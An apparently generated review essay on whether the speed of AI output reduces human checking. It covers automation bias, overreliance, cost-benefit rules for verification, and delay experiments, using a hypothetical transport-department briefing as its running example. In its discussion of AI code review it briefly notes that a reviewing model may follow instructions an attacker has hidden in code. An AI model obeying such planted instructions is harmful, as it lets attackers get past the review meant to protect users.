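# Whether Instant AI Generation Reduces Human Verification of Outputs

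## What checking an AI output involves, and which kinds of speed matter

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude write text, computer code and advice on request. They finish most jobs far sooner than a person would, and often sooner than a person could check the result. They also make mistakes, many of which are hard to spot in fluent prose. Whether their speed makes people check less is hard to answer, because "checking" covers several different acts and "speed" can refer to several different stretches of time.

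Suppose a manager in a city's transport department asks an employee at eleven o'clock for a two-page briefing on the city's contract with a bus company, to go out by noon. The employee gives an AI system the contract file and last year's passenger figures, and a minute later she has two tidy pages and 59 minutes left before the deadline.

She could spend them on verification, which means testing the briefing against something other than itself, such as a source, a calculation, a test run if the output is code, or an answer she had worked out beforehand. Rereading the two pages does not count, however slowly she does it. Suppose the briefing says passenger numbers fell by 12% and the spreadsheet shows a fall of 2%. The sentence reads well and the figure is plausible, so she will find the error only if she opens the spreadsheet.

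Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, built an experiment around three things people commonly check AI output against: their own knowledge, the material in front of them, and an outside search. Asking the same chatbot a follow-up question may not count as checking. Some participants hesitated over a wrong answer, asked the chatbot about it, and then accepted it anyway. Unless the reply points to a source the user can open, the user has only compared one output with another from the same system.

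Now suppose every figure matches the file, but the manager plans to hand copies to the bus company, and page two gives the highest price the city would pay. She needs a context check, which tests whether a correct-looking output fits the situation in which someone will use it, including the date, place, audience, purpose and whatever the text leaves out. This is strictly a kind of verification, since the meeting is also something outside the briefing, but it deserves its own name because she could trace every sentence to its source and still bring the wrong document to the meeting. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI* likewise counts correct responses that miss the user's intent as mistakes. Much of the relevant context never reaches the machine. In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues tested AI models for OpenAI on work tasks from 44 occupations and put the full context of each task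 in the prompt. They point out that working out this context often takes effort in real life, and that the models did worse with less of it.

Checking an AI output can also mean reconsidering a judgment. Suppose a briefing has accurate figures, suits its audience, and recommends renewing a contract for five years at a slightly lower price. The manager reading it agrees at once. Twenty minutes later, she realizes that the saving is small and that she would never have accepted a five-year commitment for it if she had been asked without seeing the recommendation first. No source contradicts the recommendation and nothing about the meeting rules it out, but she had weighed it hastily. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) describe the psychology behind this as anchoring, in which people start from the first information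 they see, make an effort to adjust away from it, and may stop too early when time is short. They suspect that an AI recommendation works as an anchor.

### Response delay, production time and release interval

The employee's morning contains three lengths of time that people tend to run together when they call AI fast.

Response delay is the time between a request and the first part of the answer. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues measure it as the time to the first token, which is a word or part of one. They set the delay at 2, 9 or 20 seconds and then displayed the text at 25 tokens a second, so the total time still depended on the length of the answer. At that rate, a 1,000-token briefing takes another 40 seconds to appear.

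Production time is the total time needed to make the finished piece, by hand or by machine. Writing the bus briefing by hand might take her half a day. She would spend a good part of that time reading the contract, so she would do some of the checking as she wrote. Anyone comparing production times has to state whether they include this checking.

Release interval is the time between finishing the draft and using it, here 59 minutes. Faster production can lengthen or shorten it. If the deadline stays at noon, a faster draft leaves her more time to check. If her manager learns that drafts take a minute and starts asking for them by five past eleven, she has almost none. Neither change depends on whether the system paused for two seconds or twenty before it began.

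Few AI answers are instant by the standard of older research on computer response times. That research, which Tan and colleagues summarise, found that a response feels immediate if it arrives within about a tenth of a second, and that attention drifts after about ten seconds. One exception is an answer from a response cache, described in *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), which shows an earlier answer again almost at once. Reasoning models, which compute at length before they reply, may take tens of seconds. Agents, which carry out many steps on their own, may run for hours on a large task, though most of their work comes in much shorter stretches. Anthropic reports that the median turn of Claude Code, its programming agent, lasts around 45 seconds, while turns at the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

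Even the slow AI systems are fast compared with a person doing the same work. The GDPval tasks take an expert seven hours on average. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) ran an AI model called GLM 5.2 on 220 of these tasks and compared it with experts who were also using AI, counting the experts' time for prompting, waiting, review and correction. On the tasks where the model's work was at least as good as the experts', it took about 84% less time. That figure leaves out the tasks on which the model did worse, and quality was judged by another AI model, which agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons. The time difference is large enough that the model would still be faster even if the estimate were off by a good deal.

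Checking has not sped up as much as generation. Patwardhan and colleagues report that their experts took more than an hour to grade a single comparison of finished GDPval work. The graders had to rank two or more pieces and justify their ranking, so an ordinary check of one piece would probably be faster. Still, an hour of checking is short compared with seven hours of writing, but much longer than a few minutes of generation.

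### What it means to check less

Three outcomes are often confused: the share of outputs that people check, the minutes they spend on each, and the errors they catch. These can diverge widely. In a hypothetical example, a department switches from writing its briefings by hand to generating them, and each briefing contains two errors either way.

| In one week | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings produced | 5 | 20 |
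| Briefings checked | 5 (100%) | 16 (80%) |
| Minutes on each checked briefing | 30 | 12 |
| Total minutes of checking | 150 | 192 |
| Errors present | 10 | 40 |
| Errors caught | 8 | 20 |
| Errors sent out | 2 | 20 |

Total checking time has risen by more than a quarter, but the average per briefing has fallen from 30 minutes to under ten. The staff catch more errors than they used to, but they also send out ten times as many errors as before. Someone could quote one row to argue that AI had increased checking, and another to argue that AI had reduced it.

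Time spent checking is a poor measure of errors caught. One minute with the right spreadsheet can catch more errors than ten minutes of rereading. Even long, careful examination leaves room for disagreement. The GDPval graders, with an hour or more per comparison, agreed with one another 71% of the time. A count of errors caught also means little without the total number of errors, which nobody knows in everyday work. Liu and colleagues addressed this by planting plausible errors in the chatbot's answers and looking for them in what participants handed in.

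### The comparison a causal claim needs

If the employee sends out the wrong passenger figure, speed may have had nothing to do with it. She might have missed the same error in a draft that took a colleague all morning, since people let mistakes through long before there were chatbots. A test of whether speed matters should therefore compare the same person, or people drawn at random from the same group, doing the same task with the same text, changing only how quickly the text arrives or how much time is left before its use. Speed matters if people check more and catch more errors in the slower version.

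*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, uses a similar comparison for a related question. Eighty students watched gauges and a map on a simulated flight display, and half of them had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid stayed silent on six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Yet over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. Both measures are needed to judge the aid, because it improved overall performance but made students less vigilant. The experiment doesn't directly address how fast an aid should be, because it varied whether students had one.

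Simple correlations from everyday use will not fill the gap, because users who waited longer were reading different text. Chen and colleagues explain that hard questions tend to get long answers, which take longer to write, and that reasoning models are both slower and better than others. To separate the effect of the wait from that of the text, the researchers used a French public chatbot site that randomly decided whether visitors watched a fresh answer being written or got a stored one at once. Some identical texts appeared both ways.

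It also matters which kind of timing a study changes, because a finding about one does not necessarily apply to another. Tan and colleagues delayed the first word of the AI's output. Swaroop and colleagues put a time limit on the person and did not change the AI's speed, which comes closer to shortening the release interval.

### Overreliance and automation bias

Overreliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that it is an action, not an attitude such as trust. The distinction is useful because people can over-rely on an aid even when they trust it less than it deserves. The students in Skitka's study thought the aid announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, yet they still missed events when it was silent.

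Under this definition, an employee who forwards a correct briefing without reading it has skipped verification but has not overrelied. More checking is not always better, because people can also reject or ignore good automated help, a failure that Parasuraman and Riley named disuse in 1997.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of seeking and weighing other information. The idea, like much of the work on overreliance, comes from research on automation in aviation. In a simulated engine fire in 1992, Mosier and colleagues found that 75% of pilots shut down the wrong engine when an automated checklist recommended it, compared with 25% using a traditional checklist. Similar results have since appeared in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions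 they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced readers' accuracy fell to 19.8%.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish a weak and a strong form of automation bias. In the weak form, the employee never opens the spreadsheet. In the strong form, she opens it and sees 2%, but leaves 12% in the briefing because the AI wrote it. More time could plausibly help with the weak form, but it is less clear how it would help with the strong one, because she has already looked at the spreadsheet.

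They also exclude errors that people make because they had no reasonable chance to check. If a manager allows only two minutes, the deadline is at fault. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, instead treats time pressure as a possible influence on automation bias and finds the earlier evidence ambiguous. The same hurried mistake may therefore count as automation bias in one paper but not in another.

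Most proposed remedies put back some of the time or effort that AI removes. Friction is a small obstacle added on purpose to slow acceptance, such as a box to tick before the briefing can go out. A forcing function goes further and makes the user do something, such as wait or write down her own answer, before she can see or accept the output. In staged review, the briefing must pass separate checks by different people or at different times. An employer could also require a citation for every claim, though AI systems sometimes produce fabricated citations, which refer to works, cases or quotations that do not exist.

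### What each kind of evidence can settle

Theory can offer reasons why speed should or should not reduce checking, and identify the conditions under which each outcome would occur, but it cannot establish the size of the effect. For instance, anchoring makes it likely that a hurried person will stay close to the machine's suggestion, but theory alone cannot predict how close. Plausible effects may also be untested. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent generative models worsen automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly.

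Experiments come closest to the comparison above because researchers can hold the text fixed and change only the timing, but the setting is artificial. Liu and colleagues recruited 77 people from two universities, told them to use the chatbot, and set time limits tight enough that they would need its help. This is a reasonable way to observe overreliance, but it can't reliably show how common overreliance is at work, where people can put the chatbot aside or ask for more time. Many experiments also measure something other than checking. Tan and colleagues logged prompts and copying and asked people to rate how thoughtful the answers seemed, but did not count the errors people caught.

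Usage records cover far more people, doing work they care about. A log can record the seconds between an answer and the next click, but not the employee's phone call to the finance office. If she switches to another window, she could be opening the spreadsheet or her email. Surveys can ask about these unrecorded checks, but they depend on people remembering them and not overstating how carefully they check.

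Individual cases show that an error got through, and sometimes how, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, for whether people had relied on an AI system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. The number of such incidents rose between 2015 and 2025, but so did the use of AI, and their share of all reported incidents did not rise comparably. The database also leaves out errors that someone caught and corrected in time.

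## Why faster output could reduce checking, and why it need not

Whether a check is worth making depends on what it costs and what it will probably save. Someone who wants to spend her time well should check an output when

p × d × L > c × t

where p is the chance that the output contains a serious error, d is the chance that the check finds it, L is the loss she avoids by finding it, c is the cost of a minute of her time, and t is the number of minutes the check takes.

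In the bus briefing example, c is 1 if everything is measured in minutes of staff time. Suppose one AI draft in twenty contains a serious error, a 12-minute check finds it four times in five, and undoing it after the briefing has gone out takes ten hours. The check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 600 = 24 minutes on average and takes 12, so the employee should make it. If only one draft in fifty contained such an error, the check would save 9.6 minutes on average, and she could reasonably send the briefing unchecked.

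Under this rule, the time it took to produce a draft does not affect how much checking it should get. A briefing written in a minute and one written in a morning should get the same check if they are equally likely to be wrong and an error in either would do the same damage.

The time spent waiting for the AI also has no effect on how long a reader should check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, assumes that the chance of finding an existing error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/k), where k is the average time needed to find it. Each extra minute then finds less than the one before, and the reader should stop when another minute of checking saves less than a minute of later trouble. That happens after k × ln(p × S / k) minutes, where p is the chance that the draft contains an error and S is the number of minutes saved by catching it early. If k is 5 and S is 590, a draft with a 5% chance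 of error should be checked for about nine minutes, and a draft with a chance below about 0.85% should not be checked at all. Lijo notes that the formula changes if people find errors in some other pattern, but the waiting time still only adds to the total.

Anyone who claims that speed reduces checking therefore needs a further premise. Four are plausible: people have more outputs to check in the same time, employers shorten deadlines, quick and fluent answers make readers underestimate p, and readers no longer have time to form their own answer.

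### More drafts for one reviewer

In a hypothetical example, a reviewer has 240 minutes a day for checking. When her colleagues send her 15 drafts a day, she spends 12 minutes on each. When AI lets them send 60, she can spend only 4. In both cases, 5% of the drafts contain a serious error, and her chance of finding it in t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/6), or 86% at 12 minutes and 49% at 4. Missed errors rise from about 0.10 to 1.54 a day, even though her total checking time rises from 180 to 240 minutes.

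The extra drafts and the shorter checks contribute about equally to the rise in missed errors. Checking sixty drafts at the old 12 minutes each would let through 0.41 errors a day, four times as many as before, and cutting the time to 4 minutes multiplies that by nearly four again. Speed now affects the decision rule through c, because her day is full and another minute on one draft means a minute less on the next.

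The result depends on her working alone, spreading her time evenly and checking the same way as before. The table shows what happens if any of these conditions changes.

| Situation | Minutes per draft | Total checking | Errors missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 drafts | 12 | 180 | 0.10 |
| 60 drafts | 4 | 240 | 1.54 |
| 60 drafts; she checks only the riskiest 20, which hold 80% of the errors | 12 or 0 | 240 | 0.92 |
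| 60 drafts; a tool lets her find errors three times as fast | 4 | 240 | 0.41 |
| 60 drafts, three reviewers | 12 | 720 | 0.41 |

The fixed budget is the easiest assumption to question, because the time AI saves on drafting could go into checking. Lijo imagines two analysts who use AI for a one-page brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One likes the draft and finishes in six minutes. The other checks the draft against its sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes, which is still 56 minutes faster than writing it by hand.

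If each of the 15 original drafts also took 90 minutes to write, the department spent 1,530 minutes a day writing and checking them. Checking 60 generated drafts for 12 minutes each would take 720 minutes, plus prompting time. The department could quadruple its output, check every draft as carefully as before and still have time left, as long as some of its writers switched to checking.

Quick automated checks help by lowering t. A short program can compare every figure in the bus briefing with the spreadsheet in seconds. In Lijo's model, faster checking reduces the number of errors that get through. Until the AI is accurate enough to need no checking, making it more accurate mostly saves time, because people sensibly check it less.

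Automated checks that rely on another AI also miss errors, particularly omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested five kinds of remedy for this problem in AI models judging AI-written clinical notes. None made the detection of omissions good enough to use on single notes. In an earlier experiment cited in the paper, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, but they caught omissions about as often as wrong statements. A program could therefore check the figures in the bus briefing, but the employee would still have to notice that a renewal date is missing.

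### Deadlines, fluency and first impressions

Once a machine writes the draft in a minute, checking is most of the work that remains, so a manager who wants the briefing sooner has little else to cut. Lijo calculates that in the GDPval comparison of AI models with professionals, expert review time would limit GPT-5's speed gain to 3.6 times even if its work never needed redoing. With redoing included, the gain was between 1.12 and 1.39 times.

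A manager can keep the same deadline even when AI produces the draft faster. A manager who would lose more from a wrong figure than from a late briefing has good reason to leave the employee time to check. Deadlines shrink when managers decide to use the speed that way, and they could reverse that decision while keeping the same AI system.

Fluency affects the reader's estimate of p. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which trust in chatbots was more closely tied to fluent language and apparent authority than to accuracy. In Lijo's example, a worker who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes of work per task, but dealing with the extra errors turns that into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Lijo also tested the effect of underestimating p on an AI reviewer that checked briefs against company filings. When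 told that the drafter made a tenth of its actual errors, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when told the true rate. This shows that the model's logic can hold in practice, but it isn't evidence about people.

The argument is weakest where it connects fluency to speed, because the same paragraph is just as fluent if it arrives after a minute's wait. For speed itself to reduce checking, readers would have to treat a quick answer as a sign of competence, but they could as easily take it as a sign of carelessness. The next section covers experiments with delayed answers, which test how readers interpret speed.

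The remaining premise concerns the reader's own first answer. An employee who spends a morning working with the passenger figures will probably have noticed that they barely changed, so a sentence about a 12% fall would strike her as odd. If the draft arrives before she has looked at the figures, she has no expectation to compare it with, and the anchoring that Swaroop and colleagues describe can influence her more. In the terms of the rule, d falls, because she no longer catches on a quick read the errors she would have caught before.

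Faster output could plausibly reduce checking by leaving users less time to think of their own answer, but waiting does not guarantee that they will think. A user might spend a twenty-second delay reading email. Users can also write down their own estimate before asking the AI, however fast it is. And people often consult an AI because they have no answer and no easy way to form one, so extra time may not help them.

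The evidence is thin. Valerie Chen and colleagues point out that earlier studies of AI-assisted decisions mostly measured the final choice, which reveals little about how people combine their own intuition with the AI's suggestion. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite mixed results for forcing functions, including designs that make people commit to a judgment first. Forcing functions have reduced automation bias in some one-off decisions, but three of them did not reduce it among 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

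### When people find checking worth the effort

The decision rule describes what a sensible person would do. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people follow it. Earlier experiments had found that people accepted wrong AI answers just as often when the AI explained itself as when it didn't. The researchers suspected that reading those explanations had taken about as much effort as doing the task.

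In five studies, 731 online workers had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could see the mistake.

On 10 by 10 mazes, the drawn route made no difference to overreliance, since people could solve the maze about as easily as they could check the route. It made no clear difference on 25 by 25 mazes either. On 50 by 50 mazes, which were hard to solve unaided, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. Written directions (such as "left, up, right") were much harder to check against the maze, and they did no better than the suggestion alone at any size.

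Two further studies varied the effort of checking and the reward for a correct answer. Overreliance fell to zero when the route turned blue after crossing a wall, though only 15 people saw that version. In a study of 114 people, participants accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. The last study let people work without the explanation for 100 credits or with it for fewer. They gave up more credits for the explanation when the maze was harder, and more for a drawn route than for written directions.

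These results fit the rule, since people check more when a drawn route lowers t and when a larger bonus raises L. Most participants also had a reason to hurry, because they earned a flat four dollars for about twenty minutes' work. But the researchers did not vary how quickly the AI answered, so the studies support the rule without showing whether speed changes any of its terms. The researchers also used explanations that exposed every mistake, which real AI systems seldom provide. They left open whether the results extend to tasks like writing, where there is often no single correct answer.

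In an online experiment with 200 people, however, Butz and colleagues at LMU Munich found that explanations reduced overreliance on easy decisions and that the benefit vanished as decisions got harder. The kind of explanation may account for the difference. Theirs showed which features of a case had influenced the AI, which is not much help to someone who can't judge the case herself. By contrast, people can check a line drawn through a maze of any size by seeing whether it crosses a wall.

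For the bus briefing, this suggests that a link to the exact spreadsheet cell would prompt more checking than a paragraph about how the AI reached its figure, whether the draft took a minute or an hour.

### Whether human review must turn into rubber-stamping

Some people think human checking cannot keep up with AI output. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that programmers should stop requiring a person to read every change to a program before it is accepted. Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, makes a more general case in an essay on his website. He argues that a developer writes a few hundred careful lines of code a day, while a language model produces as many in seconds. If people must approve everything the model writes, the work piles up and they check less carefully, until they approve whatever looks right. His rule is to "never pair an infinite producer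 with a finite checker", and he concludes that AI should do the reviewing as well.

Reviewers have usually been much faster than writers, so output can grow before they run out of time. Monperrus's argument assumes that review works only when the two go at similar speeds, but by his own estimate a careful reader can evaluate a research paper in a few hours, and papers take far longer than that to write. He reports that developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their hours on review. At 12%, giving four times as much code the same attention would take 48% of the week, which is feasible if AI has taken over most of the writing. Ten times as much code would take 120% of the week, and at that volume he is right that people cannot keep up by reading everything.

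He also assumes that people have to accept whatever the machine can produce. The usage records discussed later show that code output has grown, but a team can still decide how much to generate. The manager in the bus example needs one briefing, and nobody has to read fifty just because an AI could write them. Many organisations already limit how far AI runs between checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 AI systems in use, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. This is evidence that people are still involved, but it doesn't show how carefully they check.

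An overloaded reviewer can also let the queue grow instead of approving changes without checking them properly. Monperrus predicts both longer queues and weaker checks, but either one reduces the need for the other. If the team accepts the delay, every change can still get a proper reading. Whether the queue grows or the checks weaken depends on how much the team presses the reviewer to clear the backlog.

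His evidence that people rubber-stamp AI-written code is weak. He presents no new data and cites a 2015 paper, *Code reviews do not find bugs*, which predates AI coding agents by years. If that paper is right, human review was already poor at finding deep errors when people wrote all the code, so the speed of AI can't be the reason.

Monperrus acknowledges that handing the checking to AI has problems. A reviewing model may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the code, may approve code it does not understand, and may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in the code. He proposes using several independent models and keeping human reviewers for high-risk changes, unusual designs and cases where the law requires a responsible person. These exceptions bring his position close to the third row of the table above, where the reviewer gives her time to the riskiest drafts, although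 it is hard to know which drafts those are.

### Divided attention and rare errors

Research that predates chatbots gives two more reasons, besides speed itself, to expect worse checking. One is divided attention. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and the researchers recorded whether they noticed when the system missed one. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had been constantly reliable to the same degree were much worse at noticing than people whose system had alternated between high and low reliability. When monitoring for malfunctions was their only job, people did it very well regardless of the system's reliability.

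A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found the same pattern across the field. Complacency appeared when other tasks competed for a person's attention, it affected experts as well as beginners, and practice alone did not eliminate it. If the same is true of AI drafts, an employee who checks them between phone calls will do worse than one who spends the same amount of time checking without interruption. Faster output could make this worse by giving people more tasks at once, but an organisation could avoid that by letting someone work only on checking.

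The other reason is that people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for targets in images, as airport screeners look for knives. People missed 7% of the targets when they appeared in half the images, and 30% when they appeared in 1%. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

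*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies consistently attribute most of this effect to judgment and very little to eyesight. People who rarely see a target want more evidence before they report one, and they may also stop searching sooner. Feedback seems to matter too, since in several of the studies the paper reviews, the effect appeared only when people learned after each image whether they had been right. People who check AI drafts seldom learn what they missed, so the effect may be weaker for them than for people in the laboratory. Checking a figure against a spreadsheet is also a different task from scanning an image for a knife.

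It is unclear whether more time would help. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people caught many of their misses when they could correct their last response, which suggests that they had answered too fast. Yet when Wolfe and colleagues later made people respond more slowly, people missed as many rare targets as before. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one of the seven remedies the team tried worked. It mixed in bursts of frequent targets with feedback, but also produced more false alarms. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to drifting attention, which a longer wait could easily make worse.

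Errors become rarer when AI gets more accurate, whatever its speed. Because new systems have often been both faster and more accurate than old ones, lapses in checking caused by the rarity of errors could easily be blamed on speed. Reviewers may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, but still miss fewer in total. At the miss rates in the 2005 study, people would miss 35 targets in a thousand images when half the images contained one, and only 3 when 1% did. If AI errors followed the same pattern, reviewers of a more accurate system would catch a smaller share of its mistakes, but far fewer mistakes would get through for the same amount of output. The number getting through would return to its earlier level only if output grew about twelvefold.

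## Experiments that make people wait for the answer

Researchers can isolate the effect of a delay by showing a finished answer to some people later than to others. These experiments also test a possible remedy, since designers could add a delay on purpose if it makes people more careful.

While the employee in the bus example waits for her briefing, she could work out roughly what the figures should show. The wait may also change her opinion of the briefing before she reads it.

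### What people did during a chatbot's pause

Tan and colleagues' experiment came closest to everyday chatbot use. They recruited American adults who used AI assistants at least once a month, and analysed the results of 240 of them. Each person did three short writing tasks with GPT-4o, then the standard model in the free version of ChatGPT. The first word of every answer appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and each person had the same delay throughout. A pulsing cursor showed that an answer was on its way, but there was no label claiming that the AI was thinking.

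About half the participants had creation tasks. They wrote a slogan for a collaboration tool aimed at teachers, thought up activities for distracted students, and filled in the missing middle of an article about learning a second language. The others had advice tasks, such as helping a coworker who couldn't concentrate at home or finding what was missing from a memo that compared a promotion with a new job.

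Whether people waited 2 seconds or 20 had no detectable effect on how often they copied answers, pasted text, restarted the chat or sent prompts. They sent more prompts for creation tasks (an average of 6.20) than for advice tasks (5.14). Only 13 people edited an earlier prompt, and 16 asked for a new version of an answer. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed a small one.

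Opinions of the answers did differ with the delay. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers 5.76 out of 7 for thoughtfulness, compared with 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. They also rated the answers less useful after 2 seconds (6.19) than after 9 (6.44), while the usefulness rating after 20 seconds did not differ significantly from either. The same model wrote all the answers, so the wait is the most likely explanation. Ratings of trust and of how demanding or frustrating the work was did not differ with the delay.

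Afterwards, 140 people said they had noticed a delay, including about 27% of those who waited 2 seconds and 82% of those who waited 20. When the researchers asked how it had affected them, 63 described little or no effect, and 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Only five, all of whom had waited 9 seconds, described using the time productively, for instance by planning their next question or rereading the instructions. Others may have done so without mentioning it, but the low count is discouraging because the remedy depends on people using the pause.

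Twelve people said they had changed how they worked, seven of them in the 20-second group. The changes included double-checking the AI's answers, but also putting more into each prompt and asking fewer questions. Because a delay applies to follow-ups as well as the first request, an employee who has to wait each time she asks where a figure came from may stop asking.

These results don't show whether people checked more, because the researchers did not measure fact-checking or count errors. Participants also had little to look up, since a slogan can't be wrong in the way a passenger figure can. They faced no consequences for a bad answer, so they had less reason to check than people have at work.

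### Waiting long enough to form an answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, counted how often people accepted an AI's mistakes. They analysed data from 199 online workers who looked at photos of meals. For each meal, the workers had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI offered suggestions with reasons, and it identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing an ingredient that contained few.

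The researchers compared several ways of presenting the suggestion. In two of them, people saw it straight away, with an explanation and sometimes a note on how confident the AI was. Three others were forcing functions, which made people click a button to see the suggestion, choose their own answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds while a message told them "AI is processing the image". The researchers expected people to use the wait to form their own answer, which they could then compare with the AI's. Some people also worked through a set of meals without AI.

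| Meals on which the AI was wrong | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing functions | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Got the whole replacement right | 3% | 9% | 18% |

The forcing functions reduced overreliance in the choice of ingredient, but people still did much better on these meals when they had no AI to mislead them. For the full decision, which included the new ingredient, the share of people who followed the AI's whole wrong suggestion fell from 30% to 26%, but the difference was not significant.

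It is unknown how much of this came from the 30-second wait, because the percentages combine all three forcing functions. The researchers found no significant differences among the three. The wait may have worked as well as the others, or the study may have been too small to show that it worked less well.

Across all the meals, people chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing functions and 56% without them. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, and a rough calculation puts accuracy on the rest at about 67% with forcing functions and 72% without them. This suggests that forcing functions made people a little more willing to reject the AI's advice, including some they should have taken.

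Buçinca and colleagues found that the benefit also depended on how much participants said they enjoyed effortful thinking. Those who enjoyed it more got the whole replacement right on 11% of the meals where the AI was wrong, up from 2% when the suggestion appeared at once. Among the others, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. Both groups got better at choosing the ingredient, which was the easier part.

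Park's 2020 thesis, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, isolated the effect of speed. In online and in-person experiments, people did simple visual recognition tasks with advice from either a fast or a slow algorithm. They followed a good algorithm more when it was slow, and a bad one somewhat less. *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019) reached the same conclusion and suggested that a delay might be worthwhile when an algorithm advises on decisions as serious as parole. The thesis and the paper probably draw on the same experiments, so they should not count as two independent results.

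This is the best evidence that a wait by itself can help. People followed good advice more often and bad advice less often, but only the second change reduces overreliance, and it was the smaller of the two.

In interviews, Park found that people often used the wait to think about the task and to compare their own way of making an estimate with the algorithm's. In the chatbot experiment, only five people out of 140 did anything similar. The tasks may explain the difference. Someone looking at a picture can reach her own answer in seconds from the picture alone, whereas there is no correct slogan to work out in advance. The employee waiting for her briefing is in between, because in thirty seconds she could compare two passenger totals but not read the contract.

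An experiment with a search engine fits this explanation. *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021) examined whether people who look things up come to believe they already knew the answers. In one experiment, participants answered general knowledge questions unaided, with Google, or with a version of Google that delayed its results by 25 seconds. According to McCombs School of Business' *We're Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are*, ordinary Google made people more confident in their own knowledge and led them to predict better scores on future tests, but the delayed version had neither effect.

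According to PsyPost's *people attribute information they found online to their own memory*, researchers added the delay because Google normally answers before people have had time to search their memories. People who had to wait could discover that they didn't know the answer. Writing down an answer before searching also made people better judges of their own performance, according to the New Statesman (2022). Both methods seem to work by showing people what they could have produced without help.

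Ward studied what people believed about their own knowledge, not whether they checked Google's answers. Overconfidence could plausibly reduce checking, because someone who thinks she knows a subject may expect to notice any mistake.

### Why waiting raises some ratings and lowers others

A slow answer can also make people suspicious. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 people in total, none of whom actually waited for a prediction. In several studies, participants imagined doing a job such as forecasting sales, and read that a colleague or an algorithm had made a prediction "immediately" or "after a long pause".

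In a study of 486 people, participants rated a human colleague's slow predictions as much more accurate than quick ones (4.85 versus 3.34 out of 7). They rated an algorithm's slow predictions as slightly less accurate than its quick ones (4.69 versus 4.91).

Later studies found the same preference when people had to act on it. In one, 200 people saw an algorithm's predictions for 12 football matches, each with the time it had supposedly taken, either about one to three seconds or about eleven to thirteen. They picked three predictions and earned five pence for each that came true. Fast predictions made up 63.5% of their choices, compared with the roughly 50% expected if people had no preference.

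In another study, people said they were more likely to disregard an algorithm's prediction and consult a colleague instead when the algorithm was slow (3.90 out of 7, against 3.48 when it was fast). Asking a colleague is a form of verification, so slowness may have encouraged checking, though it did so by making the algorithm look bad. Participants in this study only reported what they would do.

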